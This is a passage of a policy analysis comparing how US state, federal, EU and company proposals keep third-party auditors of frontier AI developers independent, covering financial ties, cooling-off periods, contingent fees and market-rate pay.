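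IVOs themselves would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses unless a victim could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that an IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept work that exposed them to claims for a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill would largely remove the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons to expect paid auditors to stay honest.

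It relies more on revoking licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. IVO assessments would become compulsory one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client, so they would never become compulsory if no organisation qualified.

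### California: approved auditors, but no duty to hire one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems and models, sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

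SB 813 changed considerably before it passed the California Assembly. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July, a seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for exceeding it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be voluntary or, in practice, mandatory. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly in August, and the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

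Illinois requires audits but has no procedure for approving auditors. California will approve auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. A developer could use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, though Illinois law does not require this. Virginia's SB 384 only directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work.

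Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Their recommendations were due in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told the station that companies may test their models merely to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes.

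A legal duty to be audited ensures that some audit takes place, but it also encourages companies that want only a certificate to shop for a lenient auditor. Mandatory audits therefore need stronger independence rules than audits a company commissions to find its own faults.

### The European Union: outside tests, with exceptions

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for outside tests of models but not for a yearly audit of the company's conduct. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

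Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the assessment process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

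The exception for a failed search is understandable, because the field is small and some evaluators specialise in a single kind of risk. But a developer could make its search more likely to fail by offering a tight timetable or unattractive terms, and then claim the exception.

Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and if they reach their conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition covers more kinds of influence than a ban on shareholdings, but it does not specify how much income from one developer amounts to financial dependence.

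The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power in August 2026. For a large company, these fines could far exceed the penalties in Illinois.

### The White House accord and the developers' own proposals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 describes four layers of control. National Law Review sets them out:

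- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee could make auditors more independent, since auditors who report to outside directors are less exposed to pressure from the managers they examine. But the companies did not agree on who qualifies as independent, what auditors must test or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord has no legal force or penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

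OpenAI supported the audit duty in Illinois and later signed the accord, so it accepts outside audits in principle. Its disagreement with evaluators over redactions is about the terms of their work.

In 2024 Anthropic argued that governments and companies should develop third-party testing gradually, because nobody yet knew which standards would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules like those for aircraft. The company's policy framework from that month would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and would generally be free to criticise the developer, as long as it kept confidential information secret. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators.

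In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but only a federal judge could then suspend the model. Anthropic has a direct interest in who can suspend a model, because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

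The table shows where each regime stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Coverage | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | House bill | Model above 10²⁶ operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | One year after enactment |
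| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | House bill | Same model test; revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | One year after the first available IVO gets a licence |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with no audit duty for frontier developers | AI systems and models; AI auditors | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
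| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Six signatory companies | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Shown to members of Congress | Developers of frontier models | Six months after enactment, in the June framework |

### May states set stricter rules than Congress?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would probably block the Illinois audits before they begin. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. California's newer laws might survive, because SB 813 is voluntary and the AB 1405 registry is for auditors, not developers.

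Illinois legislators had also prepared for a federal law by allowing state officials to recognise a federal regime if, among other conditions, it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then comply with Illinois law by meeting the federal rules, and breaching those rules would also violate Illinois law.

The technology industry's main argument for a single federal standard is the cost of complying with many state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers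 state AI laws of every kind, so it is little guide to the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that neither the president nor a federal agency has the authority to override state law in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress has that power, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

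On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would now make federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

This change could greatly affect auditor independence. Under the July version, a state could not have made developers pay into a common fund for auditors unless Congress had done so. Under the rewritten bill, it could if its rule counted as more protective. It may be hard to decide which rules meet that test. For example, a long cooling-off period for a developer's former employees would make auditors more independent but exclude some of the people best able to find the developer's mistakes.

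Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau and colleagues think the states may still act faster than Congress, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

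## Which financial, management and employment ties disqualify an auditor?

Illinois disqualifies an auditor only for a financial interest, a term it does not define. California's new law also covers business relationships, employment and audits of the auditor's own work. No American AI law limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer. Financial auditors work under much more detailed rules, some of which Congress wrote in response to Enron.

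### Shares, options and loans

An auditor that owns shares in a developer may lose money if its report delays a product or alarms investors. Options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can create an even stronger incentive to avoid a damaging report, because a modest fall in the share price can make them worthless. Loans can also bias an audit, because an auditor that has lent money to a developer needs it to stay solvent, and one that has borrowed from a developer may fear a demand for early repayment. A developer that owns part of the auditor may have a say in who runs the audit firm.

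The Illinois General Assembly barred large frontier developers from hiring an auditor if either company "has a financial interest in the other party". Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, has almost identical wording. Both texts put the duty on the developer, so an auditor that conceals its shares in the developer does not itself break the ban.

The SEC's rule for financial auditors, Rule 2-01, is more precise. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an auditor is not independent if, at any point during the engagement, it has any direct financial interest in its client, even a single share, or a material indirect one. Direct investments include stocks, bonds, notes and options. The rule applies to the accounting firm, to "covered persons" within it and to their immediate families. Covered persons include the audit team, the people who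 supervise it and the partners in the lead partner's office.

Owning shares in a client through a fund, such as an ordinary index fund, is usually acceptable. Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* reproduces a later version of the rule, under which such a holding counts as direct if the auditor controls the fund or takes part in its investment decisions, or if the fund is undiversified and has put at least 20% of its money into the client. The SEC also forbids most loans between auditors and their clients, but an accountant may, for example, keep an ordinary home mortgage from a bank that the firm audits.

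### How far does the "financial interest" ban reach?

The Illinois ban probably does not cover individual members of an audit team, such as a researcher who holds $200,000 of the developer's shares. It applies to the "third party" that the developer hires, which will usually be an organisation, and nothing in the act treats an employee's shares as the organisation's own. The same subsection requires the audit report to list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, which would be of little use if one conflicted team member always disqualified the auditor. The ban does cover an auditor who works alone, because that person is the third party.

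One could reasonably argue for a stricter reading, because the act calls for an "independent audit" that follows generally accepted auditing standards, and accounting standards would keep the researcher off the team. A court could accept this argument, but it would be adding a rule that legislators could easily have written.

Brundage and colleagues say that, in principle, individual auditors should have no direct stake in a company they assess. But excluding everyone who holds such shares could leave too few auditors. They therefore recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the audited company, while other team members may hold some if they disclose it. This compromise is sensible for someone who runs a narrow technical test, but less convincing for a deputy who writes half the report.

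The Illinois ban may not cover a developer's affiliates (companies under common control with it). Affiliates' revenue counts toward the definition of a large developer, but the ban does not mention affiliates. An auditor with shares in a developer's parent company could argue that it has no interest in the developer itself. That argument would be weak if the developer made up most of the parent's value, but stronger if the parent were a conglomerate. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, although its emergency orders would expressly bind a developer's affiliates.

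An investor can connect a developer and an auditor that have no stake in each other. If a venture capital fund owned 10% of a developer and 40% of its auditor, the ban would not apply, yet the fund would profit from a favourable report and could probably influence who ran the auditor. Illinois officials will have only some of the information they need to notice this, because a privately held developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and who did in the previous five years, but auditors have no such duty.

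The ban probably does not cover gifts either. A developer that donates $3 million to a nonprofit evaluator gets no share of the evaluator's profits and usually cannot reclaim the money, so it has no financial interest in the evaluator in the ordinary sense. The evaluator may still depend on the developer if it hopes for another donation next year. A foundation whose wealth is mostly in a developer's shares could create a similar dependence through its grants.

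For index funds, by contrast, a literal reading of the ban may be too strict. An evaluator that keeps its reserves in a stock index fund probably owns a tiny fraction of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Illinois ban has no exemption for small or indirect holdings. If the ban also covered staff, a literal reading would exclude almost anyone with a pension. Courts will probably disregard trivial holdings, but an evaluator's lawyers cannot be sure which holdings courts would consider trivial.

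The ban also applies at the time a developer "retains" an auditor, so an auditor could sell its shares in the developer the day before signing the contract. A developer that bought part of its auditor during the audit would arguably comply until it next hired that firm. The SEC avoids this problem by applying its rule to the whole engagement.

Law firms have summarised the Illinois clause in ways that may go beyond its wording. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a ban on any financial interest other than payment for the service. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the auditor must be "financially independent of the developer". Either description could cover gifts or consulting income, which a ban on ownership stakes would not. But the act lets a developer compensate an auditor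 "for its services", without limiting those services to the audit.

The Illinois act does not expressly authorise any agency to define "financial interest", so a court may be the first to define it clearly. The penalty for hiring a conflicted auditor is also uncertain, because the act penalises a developer that fails to have an independent audit but does not list hiring a conflicted auditor as a separate violation. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit by a conflicted firm does not count as independent. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, because its daily penalties would apply to any breach of the section that contains the ban.

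### Stricter rules for licensed organisations

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, the licensed organisations that would assess very large developers. The rules would also bind subcontractors, but not the auditors who do the yearly compliance audits. A very large developer could therefore have an IVO subject to detailed rules and a compliance auditor subject to the one-sentence ban.

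An IVO would have to show that it was independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", which includes far more than the company it assesses. It would lose its licence if a material change compromised that independence. An Under Secretary who read the requirement strictly could exclude an evaluator that earned all its income from AI companies, even if each paid only a small share. But the bill elsewhere refers to "adequate" independence, which leaves room for a more practical reading. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent IVOs were.

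### Income from one developer

Neither the Illinois ban nor the FRONTIER Act's version limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, and the EU's Code of Practice gives no figure.

The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA) does set thresholds for the share of a firm's total fees that comes from one audit client. If a public interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, provides more than 15% for two years in a row, the firm must decide whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues the second year's opinion, would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level. If the share stays above 15% for five consecutive years, the firm must stop auditing that client unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to continue. For other clients, the threshold is 30% over five years. These percentages include consulting fees as well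 as audit fees.

A firm can therefore exceed the 15% threshold for several years without breaking the code, provided it takes the required precautions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms avoid "material" dependence on any client, meaning enough revenue that it could reasonably seem to threaten their independence. They note that other fields typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15%, but they do not choose a number for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one's share of revenue within 15%, and at least ten to keep it within 10%. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, and that an auditor could reduce its dependence by working for smaller AI companies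 or doing work other than auditing.

The main weakness of capping one client's share of a firm's revenue is that large accounting and consulting firms could meet almost any cap. Enron supplied less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000, but it mattered much more to the Houston partners who handled the account. IESBA's code addresses this by recognising a threat to independence when one client provides a large share of a single partner's or office's revenue. An AI rule should do the same, because a large consulting firm may have an AI audit team of 30 people who rely on two developers for nearly all their work.

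### Consulting and other services

An auditor that also consults for a client may have to review its own work, which is called a self-review threat, and may soften its criticism to protect a consulting contract worth more than the audit. After Enron's collapse, the U.S. Congress addressed both problems in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars a listed company's auditor from selling it bookkeeping, valuation, the design of financial information systems, internal auditing and management, among other services. A committee of the client's board must approve most other services in advance.

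California's AB 1405 has a self-review rule written for AI. The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars an auditor from evaluating any system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. This ban has no time limit. It does not cover unrelated consulting, but an auditor must also decline an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. A contract to help sell the developer's products might well count as such a tie, though reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself.

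If a specialist evaluator designed a developer's tests and was later asked to audit the developer's safety framework, the self-review rule would bar it from judging whether those tests were good enough. Another auditor would have to review the tests or take over the whole audit. Illinois has no explicit rule against self-review, so the developer could argue that the evaluator may do both jobs there.

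The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, provides another model. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company or any legal person connected to it, so the rule covers affiliates, unlike the one in Illinois. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have provided the company or its connected entities with other services related to the matters under audit. It must also promise not to provide such services for 12 months afterwards.

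The restriction after the audit matters because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient report with a consulting contract. AB 1405 has no such restriction. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting but do not propose a waiting period between the two.

### Board seats and family links

A member of a developer's board has a duty to act in the company's interest and may have approved the decisions under audit. The SEC bars an accounting firm's partners and professional staff from sitting on a client's board. A board seat would almost certainly fail the general test in California's AB 1405. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluators to have no management dependence on the developer. Illinois's ban would not cover an unpaid director who owned no shares, even if that person were also the auditor's chief executive.

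A developer can influence an auditor if one of the developer's executives sits on the auditor's board and helps to set its budget or choose its leaders. This tie involves no financial interest, and it is plausible among nonprofits, which often look for directors with industry experience.

Family ties can bias an audit because a critical report could damage a relative's career and the household's finances. The SEC treats shares owned by a covered person's spouse or dependents much like the covered person's own. Its employment rules cover more relatives, including parents, siblings and adult children, but restrict only some positions. For example, a covered person's brother may work in the client's warehouse but not as its chief financial officer.

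The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, issued in 2000, reduced the number of employees and relatives whose investments or jobs would disqualify an accounting firm. AI auditing could benefit from similarly narrow rules, because friendships and marriages between evaluators and developers' staff are hard to avoid in a small field. A workable rule might bar a tester whose close relative helps run the developer's safety programme or decides when to release models, and require only disclosure for most other jobs a relative might hold. Neither the Illinois ban nor section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act mentions relatives, though the audit report would have to list a family tie if it amounted to a conflict of interest.

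### Moving between developers and auditors

Former employees of a developer know where to look for problems, but they may have friends there or have helped build what they are auditing. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a different reason to be lenient. A cooling-off period, which is a minimum time between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order, reduces some of these pressures.

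Legislators substantially changed AB 1405's restrictions on auditor employment before it became law. The original bill would have barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025). By July 2025, legislators had added a ban on auditing a company that had employed the auditor during the previous 12 months (California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, *AB 1405*, 2025).

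The enacted law is narrower in most respects. An audit firm may not assign someone whose job at the company in the previous 12 months involved material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran a developer's safety tests until May could not join an audit of those tests until the following May, but a colleague from the sales department could join at once. This distinction is reasonable because it excludes the people most likely to be judging their own work without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry.

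Legislators dropped the 12-month ban on auditors taking a job with a company after auditing it. Individual auditors still may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, but they may do so as soon as they finish. This is a weakness, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can avoid antagonizing it during the audit without ever discussing a job. However, a year-long ban would make auditing less attractive to people developers are eager to hire, and audit organizations already struggle to find enough of them.

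These rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They would probably cover an audit of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but not an audit done only to comply with Illinois law. Starting in January 2029, auditors must register before doing covered work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Governor Newsom has ordered the registry to open in 2027.

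Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence requirements by following their profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Two firms bidding for the same AI audit could therefore face different employment rules.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year cooling-off rule, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. Because the firm would lose the client, it has a reason to discourage its auditors from taking these jobs. An equivalent rule for AI might apply when an auditor's former team leader becomes a developer's head of safety.

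Auditors who never change jobs can still grow too close to a client they serve for years. FindLaw explains that the SEC's rules limit the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five consecutive years with the same client, followed by five years away from it. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act limits the whole organisation to ten consecutive years of auditing the same client. Rotating individuals suits AI better than changing firms frequently, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the client. But it requires a firm with several qualified leaders, and some evaluators may have only one.

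Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors, in both directions, but don't specify a length. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they suggest that a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties. For example, a subcontractor might examine how the developer stores its model weights, but not decide whether its safeguards are adequate. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, but say this could happen under any conflict rules and suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings may help.

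### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year, including $4 million from one developer. That developer now wants to hire it for a compliance audit. One of the six people on the audit team, a tester and not the lead auditor, holds $100,000 of the developer's shares. She left the developer three years ago, so the cooling-off periods no longer apply to her. The table applies each set of rules to the two ties, the evaluator's income from the developer and the tester's shares, including rules that do not legally cover AI audits.

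| Rules | 20% of income from the developer | Tester's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 and FRONTIER Act section 4(c) | Pass | Probably pass, but the report must list any conflict |
| FRONTIER Act rules for IVOs | Unknown until the Under Secretary writes them | Unknown |
| California AB 1405 | Pass if the money is reasonable pay for audits | Unclear |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | No fixed limit | Fail |
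| International ethics code (IESBA) | Above 15%, so precautions may apply from the second year | Fail |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No fixed limit | Probably fail as a conflict of interest |
| Brundage and colleagues | Above the usual benchmarks, but they set no limit | Pass if she discloses them |

The California result is unclear because the general test applies to interests of "the auditor", here the evaluator, and does not mention individuals, although the employment rules do. The state's Government Operations Agency can adopt further independence standards, so it could settle the question before the law takes full effect.

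Under IESBA's code, the income threshold depends on whether the developer is listed on a stock exchange. It is 15% for a listed developer and probably 30% for a privately held one, which would put the evaluator well below the threshold. This distinction is odd for AI, since an auditor's mistake about a dangerous model could harm the public just as much whether or not the developer is listed.

The shares are easy to deal with. The evaluator can replace the tester, or she can sell her shares if the developer allows it. The evaluator's reliance on the developer's fees is harder to fix. To bring those fees down to 15% of its revenue, the evaluator would need about $6.7 million more from other clients each year. A 10% limit would require $20 million more than it earns now, doubling its revenue. It could also reach 15% by reducing its work for the developer from $4 million to about $2.8 million.

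If the evaluator itself owned the $100,000 of shares, Illinois would bar the developer from hiring it. If $1 million of the $4 million had paid the evaluator to design the safety tests it is now auditing, it would fail California's self-review rule. It would also fail Article 37 if it had done that work within the past year. Illinois would still not explicitly bar the developer from hiring it.

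## On what terms may a developer pay its auditor?

The Illinois act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would all let a developer pay its auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act's matching clause do not specify the size of the fee, the length of the contract or when the developer may end it. A Massachusetts proposal goes slightly further by requiring market rates.

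### The ban on contingent fees

A developer might pay its auditor nothing unless the report is favourable, or it might pay a basic fee and add a bonus for a good result. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out both kinds of contingent fee by forbidding developers to condition "any payment or the amount of any payment" on the results of the audit. Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same wording.

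Without the words about the amount, a developer could pay every auditor something and still pay the lenient ones more. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, leaves those words out and says only that payment cannot be conditioned on the results. A developer that relied on the summary might think a bonus for a favorable result was legal.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators if the payment is not tied to the evaluation's outcome, according to CNA. This condition probably applies to the amount of the payment as well as to whether it is made, since a bonus for a good result would ordinarily count as tied to the outcome. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June had no such rule for evaluators, although it suggested that they might have to disclose their pay.

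The American clauses cover "any payment", so they apply to more than the audit fee. A developer that promised an auditor a consulting contract in return for a clean report would break the Illinois rule even if the audit fee never changed. But the payment has to be conditional, so a developer that just tends to rehire auditors who please it has probably not broken the rule.

Some ordinary payment terms are harder to classify. Payment on delivery of the report is fine, because the auditor is paid even if the report is critical. Payment once the developer accepts the report is riskier, because the developer could refuse to accept a critical one. Hourly billing usually makes a critical audit more expensive, since problems take time to investigate, but the auditor's pay depends on the hours worked, not the conclusion. Hourly billing also avoids a weakness of flat fees, under which every extra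 day spent on a suspicious result reduces the auditor's profit.

Read literally, the ban could even stop a developer from paying an accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat, because that bonus depended partly on the auditor's readings. But both American clauses restrict only the developer, so a government or a common fund could still pay for accuracy.

### The older rule for financial auditors

Rule 3521 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise auditors of American listed companies, has imposed a similar ban on them for about two decades. Under the rule, an accounting firm is not independent if, during the engagement, it or an affiliate provides any service or product to an audit client for a contingent fee or a commission, or receives such a fee from the client directly or indirectly. The PCAOB counts a fee as contingent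 if it is due only when the work produces a specified result, or if its amount depends on the result. It exempts fees that a court or public authority sets, if they do not depend on a result.

Rule 3521 is broader than the AI clauses because it covers all of the firm's work for the client. An accounting firm that audits a company loses its independence if it also advises the company on tax in return for a fifth of the tax saved, even though that fee is unrelated to the audit. The payment clause in Illinois would allow a consulting firm that audits an AI developer to earn a commission on each business customer it brings to the developer, because the commission depends on sales and not on the audit's results. The auditor would still lose commissions if its report put customers off.

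The PCAOB's rule also binds the auditor, whereas the clauses in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act bind only the developer. An AI auditor that proposed a success fee to a willing developer would not itself break either clause. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act binds the auditor too, prohibiting an organisation from auditing a large online platform for a fee that depends on the result.

### Fees for licensed organisations

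Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, which governs the licensed IVOs that would assess very large developers, has no payment clause. It does not ban contingent fees or specify who pays, though the developer presumably would, since it must "retain" the IVO. Section 4(c)'s ban on contingent fees covers the yearly compliance audit, not an IVO's assessment.

The bill leaves the matter to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose conflict-of-interest rules would have to make IVOs report where their money comes from. Section 3 would also let the Under Secretary make any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. An Under Secretary would almost certainly use these powers to ban contingent fees, and would have time to do so before the first compulsory assessment. But a later Under Secretary could weaken a regulation more easily than Congress could amend a statute, and it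 is odd that the bill itself bans contingent fees for the less powerful examiner but not for the more powerful one.

The rules would also need to cover how IVOs charge. An IVO could report more often than the bill's six-monthly minimum. It would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time. On a flat yearly fee, the IVO would lose money on each of these reports and have a reason to avoid discovering that one was due. If it charged for each report, it would have a reason to write too many. A basic fee, with extra hours billed at a rate agreed in advance, would reduce both problems.

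### What would a market-rate rule add?

Even if contingent fees are banned, a developer can still pay its auditor too little or too much. An auditor on a very low fee has to cut the work short or make up the loss elsewhere, perhaps by selling the developer other services. A very high fee can reward the auditor for being agreeable, even if it doesn't depend on the findings. A market-rate rule would set both a minimum and a maximum fee.

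The clearest example in an AI proposal is the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which Senator Rush offered in July as an amendment to an economic development bill. It would require large frontier developers to have their compliance audited yearly and their models independently evaluated at least every 120 days. If no other funding is available, a developer may pay for this work "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. California's AB 1405 comes close to such a rule, because allowing reasonable pay implies that unreasonable pay might compromise an auditor's independence.

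The Massachusetts Senate passed the economic development bill and sent it to a conference committee to settle differences with the House, according to Revere Journal's *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies over the proposal for evaluations every four months.

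The Massachusetts clause limits rates but not quantities, so a developer could still reward an auditor by ordering three times as much work as the audit needs at a normal hourly price. The clause also seems to allow free audits despite its minimum rate, because it says only that a developer "may compensate" the auditor at market rates. That would suit nonprofits that live on donations, but it would also let a consulting firm audit for free in the hope of more profitable work.

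The condition about other funding is also unclear. The Massachusetts Senate text directs the Attorney General to provide or arrange money that would "supplement other sources of evaluator funding", which suggests that developers would keep paying part of the cost. Yet a developer may pay only if no such funding has been set up. On a strict reading, a small state grant could end every developer's right to pay its auditor before the state had enough money to replace those fees.

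### How could anyone set a market rate?

A market rate is easiest to find when many buyers and sellers trade similar services. Frontier AI evaluation has few buyers and few sellers, and many evaluators specialise in one risk. A developer that needs a biology evaluation may therefore find only two or three bidders, and it would be hard to tell from their prices what a good evaluation costs.

Prices also depend on bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have all of it and "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. A market rate that one side dictates may be too low to pay for careful work. In Gujarat, for example, the usual price of an audit at a textile plant was about 60% of what a proper audit cost, so a rule requiring the market rate would have protected bad audits.

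Starting from costs is therefore safer. Suppose a compliance audit needs six people for ten weeks, or 2,400 hours. At $275 an hour, including overheads, labour costs $660,000. Computing power and secure equipment add $140,000, for a total of $800,000. A 25% margin for profit and risk brings the fee to $1 million. A regulator could accept any fee within, say, 20% of that figure and ask for an explanation of anything outside the range. An offer of $300,000 would fail because, after computing power and equipment, it would cover only about 580 hours of labour, less than a quarter of the time needed.

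The weak point in this method is deciding whose pay to use as a comparison. The people best able to audit a frontier developer could often work for one, so an hourly rate based on ordinary accountants' pay would be too low to attract them. Computer security firms that test clients' defences are probably a better comparison, since they also compete with technology companies for staff.

Disclosure would gradually improve the estimates. American listed companies publish what they pay their auditors, so investors can notice an unusual fee. The Massachusetts proposal would have auditors report their pay for each engagement to the Attorney General, who could compare fees across developers even if the figures stayed confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would report their revenue to the Under Secretary, and the Government Accountability Office would study the market every year, including whether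 there are enough IVOs to meet demand.

### What does a fixed fee leave open?

A developer that pays a fixed fee at a fair market rate can still reward or punish its auditor in many ways. Most importantly, it decides each year whether to rehire the auditor. It can also offer the auditor consulting work afterwards. Accenture already helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases about Accenture's new evaluation role.

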